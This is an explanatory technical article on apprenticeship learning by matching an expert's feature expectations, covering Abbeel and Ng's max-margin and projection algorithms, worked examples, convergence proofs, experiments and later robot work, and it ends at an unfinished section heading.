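# Apprenticeship learning by matching an expert's feature expectations

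## The problem: learning from an expert whose reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent, such as a robot or a simulated car, from recordings of an expert doing the task. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions step by step to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that grades each situation the agent can get into, and a designer usually supplies it. In apprenticeship learning, the agent instead has the expert's behaviour and a list of things that might affect the reward. It has to perform about as well as the expert, as measured by a reward it never observes.

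*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the problem the form that later work builds on. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from the behaviour it motivates. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea through Russell's work of 1998 back to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Abbeel and Ng's contribution was to notice that an apprentice often doesn't need to recover the expert's true reward.

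Abbeel and Ng's motivating case is highway driving. A competent driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and doesn't change lanes too often. Most drivers could quickly list these preferences, but to write a reward function, somebody also has to put a number on each one and so decide, for instance, how many extra lane changes a slightly longer following distance is worth. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive but could not confidently specify such a reward. The true reward can be described in English as the driver's "personal happiness", but an algorithm needs it as a function of the cars' positions and speeds.

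Engineers usually get round this by adjusting the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng considered this a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning, based on conversations with engineers and their own experience with several robots rather than on measurements. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) still cite the difficulty of reward design as a reason to learn from demonstrations, and add that an optimiser can exploit a carelessly written reward in ways its designer did not intend.

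An alternative is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action in each state. This needs no reward, but it gives the learner little guidance in states the expert never visited. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections missing from the demonstrations. A learner that infers the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can apply it anywhere on the map.

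### The decision process and its features

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward. In apprenticeship learning, everything except the reward is known. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time or on what happened earlier.

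Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t, so the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where s and a are the state and action at each step and E averages over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 10, so an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a value of 10.

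The designer's list is written as k features, which are known functions φ₁, …, φ_k of the state and action with values between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had fifteen. Five recorded which lane the car was in, counting off-road left and off-road right as lanes. The other ten recorded the distance to the closest car in that lane, rounded to whole car lengths, with zero meaning a collision.

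The central assumption is that the reward is linear in these features:

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a)

for some weight vector w that the learner doesn't know. Weights may be negative, as one would want for collisions. Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, a total that mathematicians call the 1-norm and write ‖w‖₁. This keeps every reward between −1 and 1 and costs nothing, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which of two policies is better. Linearity is a stronger demand, though how strong depends on the list. With a separate feature for every state-action pair any reward at all is linear, but then the list no longer summarises anything.

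Linearity makes the value of a policy easy to take apart. Substitute w·φ for R in the definition of V(π). The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

V(π) = E[ w·φ(s₀,a₀) + γ w·φ(s₁,a₁) + … ] = w·E[ φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + … ] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π), which Abbeel and Ng call the policy's feature expectations, holds the expected discounted total of each feature under π. It has k entries regardless of the number of states. Two policies with the same μ have the same value under every reward that is linear in the features, including the true one.

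A policy's occupancy measure is the expected discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair, and its entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ). Summing the pairs' features, each weighted by its expected discounted visits, gives μ(π). This sum can lose information, since policies that visit quite different states may still have the same feature expectations.

The learner tries to match the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. It estimates them by averaging the discounted feature totals over m recorded runs, and the error shrinks as m grows. We assume for now that μ_E is known exactly. Abbeel and Ng don't require the expert to be optimal, only to be trying to maximize the unknown reward, and their main guarantee holds even without this assumption.

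### A three-action example

The smallest useful example has a single state and three actions, each of which leads back to that state. Action A has features (1,0), action B has (0,1) and action C has (0,0). The discount factor is 0.9, so the discount weights add up to 10. Always playing A therefore gives feature expectations (10,0), always playing B gives (0,10), and always playing C gives (0,0).

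The expert plays A half of the time, B 30 percent of the time and C 20 percent of the time, choosing afresh at every step. Its expected discounted visits are therefore 5 to A, 3 to B and 2 to C, which is its occupancy measure, and its feature expectations are

μ_E = 5·(1,0) + 3·(0,1) + 2·(0,0) = (5,3).

The feature expectations of all possible policies fill the triangle with corners (10,0), (0,10) and (0,0). This triangle is the problem's feature expectation polytope, and the expert's feature expectations lie inside it, away from every edge.

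None of the three "always" policies is near (5,3), but a lottery over them lands on it exactly. Draw one policy before the first step, taking always-A with probability 0.5, always-B with 0.3 and always-C with 0.2, and then follow it for the whole run. This is a mixed policy. Its feature expectations are the average of its components' feature expectations, with the lottery probabilities as weights:

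0.5·(10,0) + 0.3·(0,10) + 0.2·(0,0) = (5,3).

The same averaging works in any MDP, because a mixed policy draws one of its component policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. This makes mixed policies convenient in the theory, because some mixture of a few policies will match a target if their feature expectations surround it.

The expert and the mixed policy have the same μ, and so the same value under every w, but their behaviour varies very differently between runs. Take w = (1,0), so that only A earns reward. The mixed policy collects 10 on half of its runs and nothing on the other half. The expert, randomising at every step, collects about 5 on nearly every run. The standard deviation of its total is about 1.1, against 5 for the mixed policy. Similarly, a driver who spends half of each trip in the left lane and half in the right has the same average time in each lane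 as a fleet in which half of the cars always stay in the left lane and the rest always stay in the right. Whether this difference matters depends on the application, but a linear reward cannot reflect it, because a policy's value then depends only on its expected feature totals.

In this example, a coin tossed at every step gives the same μ as a coin tossed once, but only because there is one state. Suppose instead that a car can reach a petrol station either by two left turns in a row or by two right turns. Tossing a coin once before setting out gets the car there every time, but tossing one at each junction gets it there only half of the time. To reproduce a lottery with a stationary policy, one has to set the action probabilities separately in each state. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to do this for any mixed policy.

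### Why demonstrations do not reveal the reward

The natural plan would be to infer w from the demonstrations and then optimise for it. It runs into trouble that Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. In the notation above, the expert's policy is optimal under w if

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π.

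The weight vector w = 0 makes the expert's policy optimal whatever the expert did, because every reward is then zero and so every policy has value zero.

Many nonzero rewards can also explain the same behavior. If the expert in the example instead always played A, its feature expectations would be (10,0), and the condition would reduce to w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₁ ≥ 0. The vectors (1,0), (0.6,0.4) and (0.6,−0.4) all satisfy it, as do infinitely many others, and more demonstrations in this environment would not distinguish between them. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that choose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the demonstrations provide no evidence that the expert's actual reward is the one with the largest margin.

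The original expert, which plays A, B and C 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, gives an even worse result. Its value is a weighted average of the values of always playing A, B and C, so it can equal the best of the three only if all of them tie. Always playing C is worth zero, so both weights must be zero. The only linear reward that makes this expert optimal is therefore zero everywhere and carries no information. A method that required an optimal expert would return nothing useful here, and human demonstrators are surely more often like this expert than like the one that always plays A.

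The harm from this ambiguity depends on how the learned reward is used, and it is considerable if the reward is carried over to a new task. For example, if action A is removed from the environment of the expert that always plays A, a learner that settled on (0.6,0.4) will now play B, one that settled on (0.6,−0.4) will play C, and one that settled on (1,0) will have no preference. All three fit the demonstrations perfectly. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied this kind of situation in their work on repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts for a person across a sequence of tasks and receives a new demonstration each time its choice surprises the person. Their agent can narrow down the reward because the tasks change.

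Often, though, the agent only has to do the demonstrated task in the same environment as the expert. The reward is then only a means of getting a good policy, and the learner does not need to know the reward if it can guarantee the policy's value another way.

### From matched features to matched value

Let π be any policy the learner might adopt, and let d = μ_E − μ(π) be the difference between the expert's feature expectations and its own. Since the value of each policy is w·μ, the gap between their values is

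|V(expert) − V(π)| = |w·μ_E − w·μ(π)| = |w·d|.

The weights are still unknown, but the assumptions limit their size. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

|w·d| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖d‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. A vector's Euclidean length never exceeds its 1-norm, so ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 implies ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's value, for every allowed w at once. This is the step on which Abbeel and Ng's whole approach rests. The learner never needs to find out which w is the true one.

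A slightly different argument makes better use of the 1-norm. Write the product out coordinate by coordinate and replace each gap |d_i| by the largest of them:

|w·d| ≤ |w₁||d₁| + … + |w_k||d_k| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_k|) · max|d_i| = ‖w‖₁ ‖d‖∞,

where ‖d‖∞ stands for the largest coordinate gap. With ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the value gap is at most the largest shortfall or excess in any single feature. This bound is never looser than the Euclidean one under the same assumption, and it can be tighter by a factor of up to √k, which is about 3.9 for the fifteen driving features.

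Suppose a learner in the three-action example plays A 20 percent of the time, B 70 percent and C 10 percent. Its feature expectations are (2,7), so d = (3,−4), which has a Euclidean length of 5 and a largest coordinate gap of 4. If ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the value gap is at most 4, and it reaches 4 at w = (0,−1), where the expert's value is −3 and the learner's is −7. If the only restriction is ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the value gap is at most 5, and it reaches 5 at w = (0.6,−0.8), where the expert's value is 0.6 and the learner's is −4.4.

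Which one applies therefore depends on the assumption, which differs between sources. Gammelli and colleagues assume ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, saying this keeps rewards bounded by 1. That isn't quite right for features between 0 and 1, where the bound is √k. For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and both features equal to 1, the reward is 1.4. Their derivation of the Euclidean inequality doesn't use this claim, so the error doesn't affect it.

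Whether a given ε is small also depends on γ, because feature expectations grow with 1/(1 − γ). A distance of 0.1 is small when they can reach 10, as in the example, but would be large if γ were 0 and they could reach only 1. Abbeel and Ng multiply by 1 − γ when they plot distances, which puts every feature back on a scale from 0 to 1.

The converse also holds. If a policy's value is within ε of the expert's for every w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, then putting all the weight on one feature at a time shows that every coordinate gap is at most ε. So for a learner that knows only this bound on w, staying close to the expert's value under all rewards is the same requirement as matching the expert's features. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms look for a policy, or a random mixture of policies, that meets it. Osa and colleagues point out that several policies can share the same expected feature counts, so a method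 that needs a unique answer has to add a further condition.

A learner that matches the expert also reproduces the expert's failings. Under w = (1,0), always playing A earns 10, twice what the expert gets, but a learner that lands exactly on (5,3) earns only 5. If the signs of the weights are unknown, the learner can't safely try for more. Wherever else in the triangle it moves, the true weights could point from its new position back towards (5,3), in which case it would do worse than the expert. If the learner knew that neither weight was negative, it could safely play C less and A and B more.

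## The max-margin and projection algorithms

In the three-action example, it was easy to find a mixture that matches the expert's feature expectations because there were only three policies to mix. An MDP with four actions in each of 16,384 states has 4^16,384 deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in the same state), which is too many to list. Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms avoid listing them by using a standard MDP solver. Given some reward weights, the solver finds a policy with the highest possible value under them, called the best response to the weights. Both algorithms call the solver repeatedly with different weights and collect the policies it returns. They differ in how they choose the next weights.

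### The max-margin algorithm

Write μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … for the feature expectations of the policies collected so far. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations, μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, under which the expert beats the best of the collected policies by the widest margin. Call this margin t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Use the solver to find the best response to w.
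5. Compute the feature expectations of this new policy, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

In symbols, step 2 computes

t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of [ min over j of w·(μ_E − μ_j) ].

Choosing the weights w is the inverse reinforcement learning step, since it guesses what reward the expert might be maximizing. Under a good guess, the expert outperforms every policy already in the collection. The guess is useful even though it may be far from the true reward. The solver could always choose to behave as the expert does, so its best policy under w must do at least as well as the expert. Adding that policy to the collection removes the expert's lead under w, so the next guess must be different.

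The margin t is also the distance from μ_E to q, the mixture of collected policies whose feature expectations are nearest to μ_E. If w points from q towards μ_E, every collected policy lies on or behind the plane through q perpendicular to w, so the expert leads each of them by at least this distance. No other w gives a larger margin, because the expert's lead over the best collected policy is at most its lead over q, which is at most the distance by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A small t therefore means that some mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the expert.

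Abbeel and Ng pointed out that step 2 is the same problem that a support vector machine solves. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, placed to make the gap between the groups as wide as possible. Here one group contains only μ_E, and the other contains μ₀, μ₁ and so on. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and t is the width of the gap. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* uses this equivalence to describe the loop as a contest between a classifier and an imitator. The support vector machine finds a way to distinguish the expert from every policy tried so far, and the reinforcement learner then looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert.

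The constraint on w makes the problem quadratic. Everything else in step 2 is linear in w and t, but ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 means w₁² + … + w_k² ≤ 1, which is a ball, and a linear program only allows regions with flat sides. An equivalent form fixes the margin at 1 and looks for the shortest w:

minimise w₁² + … + w_k² subject to w·(μ_E − μ_j) ≥ 1 for every j.

This problem has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, so any quadratic programming package can solve it. Dividing the solution by its length gives the w of step 2, and t is the reciprocal of that length. If some mixture matches the expert exactly, then t is zero and no w satisfies the constraints.

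Abbeel and Ng constrain the 2-norm of w in step 2, although the true weights satisfy ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. The 2-norm constraint is looser, so the algorithm still guards against every reward it has to, along with some others. Constraining the 1-norm instead would make the step a linear program, because the 1-norm ball has flat sides.

### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm gets rid of the quadratic program. Instead of comparing the expert with every collected policy, it keeps a single running point μ̄, which is always the feature expectations of some mixture. It starts at μ̄ = μ₀ and sets

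w = μ_E − μ̄ and t = ‖μ_E − μ̄‖₂,

so the weights point straight from the running point to the target. If t is still above ε, the solver finds the best response to w. Call its feature expectations μ_new. The algorithm then draws a line from μ̄ to μ_new and moves μ̄ to the point on this line nearest to μ_E:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄), where α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂².

This is the orthogonal projection of μ_E onto the line, and it takes a few sums over the k features. Each new policy still requires a call to the solver, which will usually be the slowest step.

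The original version of the algorithm returns the collection of policies and leaves the mixture to a later calculation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) adds one line that updates the mixture at each iteration. The new policy gets probability α and the probabilities of all the earlier ones are multiplied by 1 − α, so the mixture's feature expectations always equal μ̄. This requires α to lie between 0 and 1, which is guaranteed if μ_E is exact. When μ_E is only an estimate, α can fall outside that range, and Zahavy and colleagues clip it to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

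### Both algorithms on the three-action example

Always playing A, B or C gives feature expectations of (10,0), (0,10) or (0,0), respectively, and the expert's are (5,3). Suppose both algorithms start from always playing C.

The expert is √34, or about 5.83, from (0,0). Max-margin points w from (0,0) to (5,3), which is about (0.86, 0.51) after scaling to length 1. Under these weights, always playing A is worth 8.6 and always playing B is worth 5.1, so the solver returns A. The nearest mixture of C and A plays each half of the time and sits at (5,0), 3 away from the expert. The direction from there to the expert is (0,1), which rewards only B, so the solver returns B. In support vector terms, the boundary before B is added is a horizontal line at height 1.5, with the expert above it and A and C below. Adding B puts the expert inside the triangle formed by the three policies, so the margin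 is zero and the algorithm stops. The exact match is the lottery from the first section, with probabilities 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

The projection algorithm also selects A first, moves to (5,0), and then selects B. It can then only move along the line from (5,0) to (0,10), which does not pass through the expert's feature expectations. The nearest point on the line is (3.8, 2.4), which is 1.34 away from them.

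| Policy just added | Max-margin: distance left | Projection: distance left |
|---|---|---|
| C (the start) | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1.34 |
| A again | – | 0.99 |

The algorithms differ in the mixtures they can reach. Max-margin can reweight the whole collection at every step, whereas projection fixes the ratios among its old policies and only chooses how much of the new one to add. After B arrives, the projection mixture plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38, which is nearly twice as much C as necessary. Any step that lowers C's share also lowers A's or B's, so the algorithm goes back and forth between A and B, and C's share falls a little each time. After the algorithm adds A a second time, the probabilities are 0.46, 0.21 and 0.33. After twelve updates the distance is still 0.23.

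Max-margin looks better in this example than it would in general because there are so few policies. As long as t is above zero, the expert has a higher value under w than every policy in the collection, so the best response must be a policy that isn't in the collection yet. If the solver always returns deterministic policies, max-margin must therefore match the expert exactly after finitely many calls, and with three policies it needs at most two calls after the start. With 4^16,384 policies, this argument doesn't give a useful bound on the number of iterations, so a different one is needed.

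### Using the returned policies

When max-margin stops, it has collected n + 1 policies. For every w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, at least one of them has a value no more than ε below the expert's, but which one depends on w. In the example, always playing A beats the expert if only A earns reward, always playing B beats it if only B does, and always playing C beats it if both are penalised. None of the three does as well as the expert under all weights.

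Abbeel and Ng suggested two ways to get a single policy from this. The first is to have a person test the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. The person doesn't need to test all n + 1, because by Carathéodory's theorem some mixture of at most k + 1 of them has the same feature expectations as the mixture closest to the expert, where k is the number of features. A mixture's value is an average of its members' values, so under any w at least one of those policies is as good as the mixture. With the fifteen driving features, the person has to test at most sixteen policies.

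The second way needs no person. A quadratic program finds the probabilities λ₀, …, λ_n for which the mixture's feature expectations are closest to μ_E:

minimise ‖μ_E − (λ₀μ₀ + … + λ_nμ_n)‖₂ subject to λ_j ≥ 0 and λ₀ + … + λ_n = 1.

The resulting mixed policy has a value within ε of the expert's under every allowed reward. If a stationary policy is needed, Syed and colleagues' method can convert the mixed policy into one.

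If only A earns reward in the example, a person who looks through the three policies and picks always-A gets twice what the mixture earns. But the person has to recognise good behaviour on sight, which means supplying the knowledge about the reward that the learner was missing. The mixture is safer if nobody can do that reliably.

Both guarantees average over the starting states. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues state a stricter goal, which is to match the expert's feature expectations from each starting state. A policy can match the average without doing this, for example by driving too far left from one starting state and too far right from another.

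### Why the algorithms stop

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 says that both algorithms reach t ≤ ε after at most

n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The number of states and actions doesn't appear, although it does affect how long each call to the solver takes. The proof below follows theirs, with a slightly shorter last estimate. It takes the projection algorithm first and assumes that μ_E is exact.

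Let d be the current distance from μ̄ to μ_E. Write u = μ_E − μ̄, which has length d, and v = μ_new − μ̄ for the vector from the running point to the new policy. The new policy is a best response to u, so it is worth at least as much as the expert under u:

u·μ_new ≥ u·μ_E.

Subtracting u·μ̄ from both sides gives u·v ≥ u·u = d², the inequality on which the whole proof relies. It means that the new policy lies at least as far from μ̄ as the expert does, measured in the direction of the expert.

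The update moves μ̄ to the foot of the perpendicular from μ_E onto the line along v. By Pythagoras,

(new distance)² = d² − (u·v)²/‖v‖² ≤ d² − d⁴/‖v‖².

The foot of the perpendicular must also lie between μ̄ and μ_new, since otherwise it isn't a mixture of them. It does if 0 ≤ u·v ≤ ‖v‖². The left inequality follows from d² ≤ u·v. For the right, Cauchy-Schwarz gives (u·v)² ≤ d²‖v‖² ≤ (u·v)‖v‖², and dividing by u·v gives the result.

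It remains to bound the length of v. Every feature is between 0 and 1, so every discounted total is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Both μ̄ and μ_new therefore sit in a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1/(1 − γ), and the longest distance within it is the diagonal, R = √k/(1 − γ). Putting ‖v‖ ≤ R into the last inequality gives

new distance ≤ d · √(1 − d²/R²).

While d is above ε, each iteration multiplies the distance by at most √(1 − ε²/R²), which is no more than exp(−ε²/(2R²)). The first distance is at most R, so after n iterations it is at most R·exp(−nε²/(2R²)). This falls to ε once

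n ≥ (2R²/ε²) · ln(R/ε) = 2k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · ln( √k/((1 − γ)ε) ),

which is the bound in the theorem.

For max-margin, let μ̄ be the mixture of the collected policies' feature expectations that is nearest to the expert's. Max-margin's w points in the same direction as u, so the best response satisfies the same inequality. Mixtures of the enlarged collection include every point on the segment from μ̄ to μ_new, including the one projection would have chosen. Max-margin picks the nearest point overall, so its distance shrinks by at least the same factor.

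The key step, Lemma 3 in Abbeel and Ng's appendix, is printed with a bound of k/(1 − γ) on the lengths. This is correct but looser than √k/(1 − γ), and using it to prove the theorem would give k² instead of k. Their proof of the theorem uses √k, so the theorem is unaffected.

If μ_E is an estimate, it might not be the feature expectations of any policy. For example, if actions sometimes fail at random and by luck very few failed in the recorded runs, the average of those runs may be better than any policy can achieve in expectation. The inequality u·v ≥ d² can then fail to hold. In their longer proof, Abbeel and Ng handle this by showing convergence to a small ball that is centered on the estimate and touches the set of achievable points.

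The solver might also be imperfect. Abbeel and Ng said only that this causes no special difficulty. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, derive an iteration bound for a solver whose policy can fall short of the optimum by ε_RL. Their bound has ε² − ε_RL in the denominator where Abbeel and Ng's has ε², because the key inequality in the proof weakens to u·v ≥ d² − ε_RL, which no longer guarantees progress once d² is as small as ε_RL. To match the expert to within 0.1, the solver's error therefore has to be below 0.01. Ambainis and Lim also give a quantum version whose running time per iteration scales quadratically better with the number of features and actions, but much worse with ε and 1 − γ.

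The theorem's worst-case bound is very pessimistic. For the three-action example with ε = 1, the explicit bound above allows about 1,060 iterations, but projection gets within 1 after adding three policies to the starting one, and max-margin finishes after adding two. Zahavy and colleagues use results from convex optimisation to show that the logarithm in the bound is unnecessary and that a modified projection method converges much faster in ε.

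### The 2004 experiments

Abbeel and Ng tested both algorithms on grids of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 percent of the time the move failed and became a random one. They divided the grid into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave each region a feature that is 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. Each region had a 10 percent chance of carrying a positive reward, so a typical grid had about six such regions. The discount factor was 0.99, and the expert was an optimal policy for the hidden reward.

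The first test gave the algorithms the exact μ_E and tracked the distance to it over 30 iterations, averaged over 40 runs. They converged at similar rates, with projection slightly ahead. This is consistent with the proof and the three-action example, because max-margin makes at least as much progress as projection in any one step from the same point, but after a few steps the two have collected different policies and are at different points. The result suggests that the simpler projection algorithm loses little in practice. Distances in the plot are no more than 0.04 on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1. The bound guarantees a distance of 0.04 on this scale only after about 424,000 iterations.

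The second test varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and measured performance as a fraction of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler kinds of imitation. One copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each region. One of these chose each action as often as the expert did there, and the other always chose the expert's most common action. With few demonstrations, the region rules did better than copying, but they never reached the expert's level because they couldn't steer differently in different parts of a region. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm got close to the expert with only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. It needed even fewer when they told it which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

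The setting favoured the algorithm. It was given the grid's transition probabilities, which the three baselines didn't use, and the true reward was exactly linear in its features. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy in the returned set, measured with the true reward, which is the policy a person with perfect judgement would pick. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the automatically computed mixture would have done. Still, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations, plausibly because it had to learn only 64 numbers, while the copying baseline needed examples of the expert's actions in up to 16,384 cells.

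The second experiment used the driving simulator and the fifteen features described in the first section. The car drove at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Its five actions steered it into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm estimated μ_E for each style from its single recording of 1,200 samples. The algorithm then ran for 30 iterations, solving for each best response in a discretised version of the simulator, and the authors picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

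The five driving styles were deliberately varied. The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first and then preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third kept to the right lane but swerved off the road to avoid cars, and a fourth drove off the road on the right but came back to hit cars in the right lane. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. The table gives some of the figures Abbeel and Ng reported for each style, with the driver's figure first and the learned policy's second.

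| Style | Collision | Right lane | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 / 0.0001 | 0.5983 / 0.6041 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 / 0.1332 | 0.4700 / 0.5759 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.7058 / 0.7447 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 / 0.0569 | 0.2908 / 0.2666 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 / 0.0542 | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.0094 |

The driver's figures are all whole numbers of samples out of 1,200, so they appear to be shares of the driving time. The nasty driver was in collision for 140 samples, or 14 of the 120 seconds. The policy learned from it collided slightly more often, while the nice policy almost never collided. The weights also look sensible. They penalize collisions for the two careful styles, reward them for the two aggressive ones, and are near zero for the driver who ignored other cars. Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory gives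 no guarantee about the weights.

The match is looser in places. The nasty driver spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32 percent. But the theoretical guarantee of a close match applies only to the mixture, and these are single policies chosen by eye. In one of the two right-lane styles, the driver's figures are 0.7058 for the right lane and 0.2908 for off the road on the right. In the other style the same two figures are swapped, which may be a coincidence or a mistake in the table.

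No true reward was specified for any driving style, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure performance here and claimed only that the learned policies qualitatively mimicked each style. The experiment does show that the method has no built-in standard of good driving, since it learns to ram other cars from a driver who does so.

By 2010 the algorithm served as a baseline for newer methods. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) compared it on a highway task with maximum margin planning and their own method, which builds its features. They filmed all of the learned policies on a stretch of road outside the training data.

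### Later work on robots

Abbeel and Ng later used the name "apprenticeship learning" for work on several real robots. This work is sometimes cited as a success of the 2004 algorithm, but the methods it used varied.

Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) took a similar approach in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*. A robotic car's path planner scores possible routes with a cost function made of several terms. They inferred how to weight such terms from a few demonstrated trajectories and applied the result to a robotic car in a parking lot. Their goal was to find good trade-offs between the terms, so they wanted the weights themselves, whereas the 2004 algorithms used weights only to generate policies.

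The best-documented robot is LittleDog, a small four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics that had to cross rough terrain. It has twelve joints and an eighteen-dimensional state, so solving the full MDP was infeasible. Even an expert finds it hard to demonstrate every footstep of a good crossing. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng therefore split the task between a high-level planner, which chose a path for the robot's body, and a low-level planner, which chose footsteps along it. Both planners used the same weights on features such as the slope and roughness of the ground under the feet.

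Their training method kept the linear reward and the support-vector machinery but dropped feature matching. It looked for a single short vector w that scored the expert's body path higher than every other path by a margin, and each footstep the expert recommended higher than every other foothold within reach. Slack variables let the method break some of these constraints for a penalty, since the expert might make mistakes. There were too many path constraints to write down, so the algorithm started with none, solved for w, planned the best path under it, added a constraint if that path violated one, and repeated. This loop closely resembles the max-margin algorithm, but it ends with one reward function, which the robot then uses to plan on terrain it has never seen.

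Kolter and colleagues explain that with slack allowed, the exact solution is w = 0, because the expert's path is among the paths it must beat by a margin, and no path can beat itself. Other methods avoid this by requiring a smaller margin over policies that resemble the expert's, and Kolter and colleagues did the same in the experiments that used only path demonstrations. The 2004 algorithm has no slack, and it stops when its constraints become impossible to satisfy, which means it has found a mixture that matches the expert.

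The training data consisted of one demonstrated path and 20 corrected footsteps on an easy terrain, which took about ten minutes to collect. LittleDog then crossed that terrain in 31.0 seconds and a harder, unseen one in 35.3 seconds. With the footstep corrections alone, it took 33.5 seconds on the easy terrain and 45.7 on the harder one, where it chose a roundabout route. With the path alone it fell on both, and with no training it took 40.3 seconds on the easy terrain and fell on the other. Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning controllers by hand, and none was significantly better than the learned one. The results cover only two terrains, with a single time for each condition, so the falls are stronger evidence than the small differences in time. *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) later described a fuller system that combined learning with quick recovery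 and replanning when a step went wrong.

The helicopter work differs most from the 2004 algorithm. Abbeel (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics*, describes a system that uses demonstrations to learn a model of the machine's dynamics and a target trajectory, meaning a position and orientation at each moment. A controller then tries to follow this trajectory. Abbeel and Ng had ruled out copying a trajectory for highway driving because the traffic is different every time, but an aerobatic manoeuvre is much the same on each flight.

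## Faster convergence through convex optimisation

Each iteration of the 2004 algorithms costs a full call to an MDP solver, so the number of iterations matters. Zahavy and colleagues looked for a better count by treating the task as convex optimisation, which minimises bowl-shaped functions over regions without dents or holes. The region here is the feature expectation polytope, K for short, and the function is half the squared distance to the expert:

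minimise h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖₂² over all x in K.

If μ_E is exact, the minimum is zero and the minimiser x* is μ_E. If μ_E is an estimate that no policy achieves, x* is the point of K nearest to it. The goal is to find x* and a mixed policy that achieves it.

Computing x* directly would require a description of K. Its corners are feature expectations of deterministic policies, and with |S| states and |A| actions there can be |A|^|S| of them, too many to list. Projected gradient descent, which steps downhill and then returns to the nearest point of K, doesn't help because finding the nearest point is the original problem. Occupancy measures describe K with only one variable per state-action pair, and the linear program in a later section uses this description.

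Minimising a linear function c·x over K is much easier. A linear function on a polytope always has a minimum at some corner, and c·μ(π) is the value of π under the weights c. The MDP solver therefore finds a minimiser by computing the best response to −c, whose feature expectations are the minimising point.

### The projection algorithm as Frank-Wolfe

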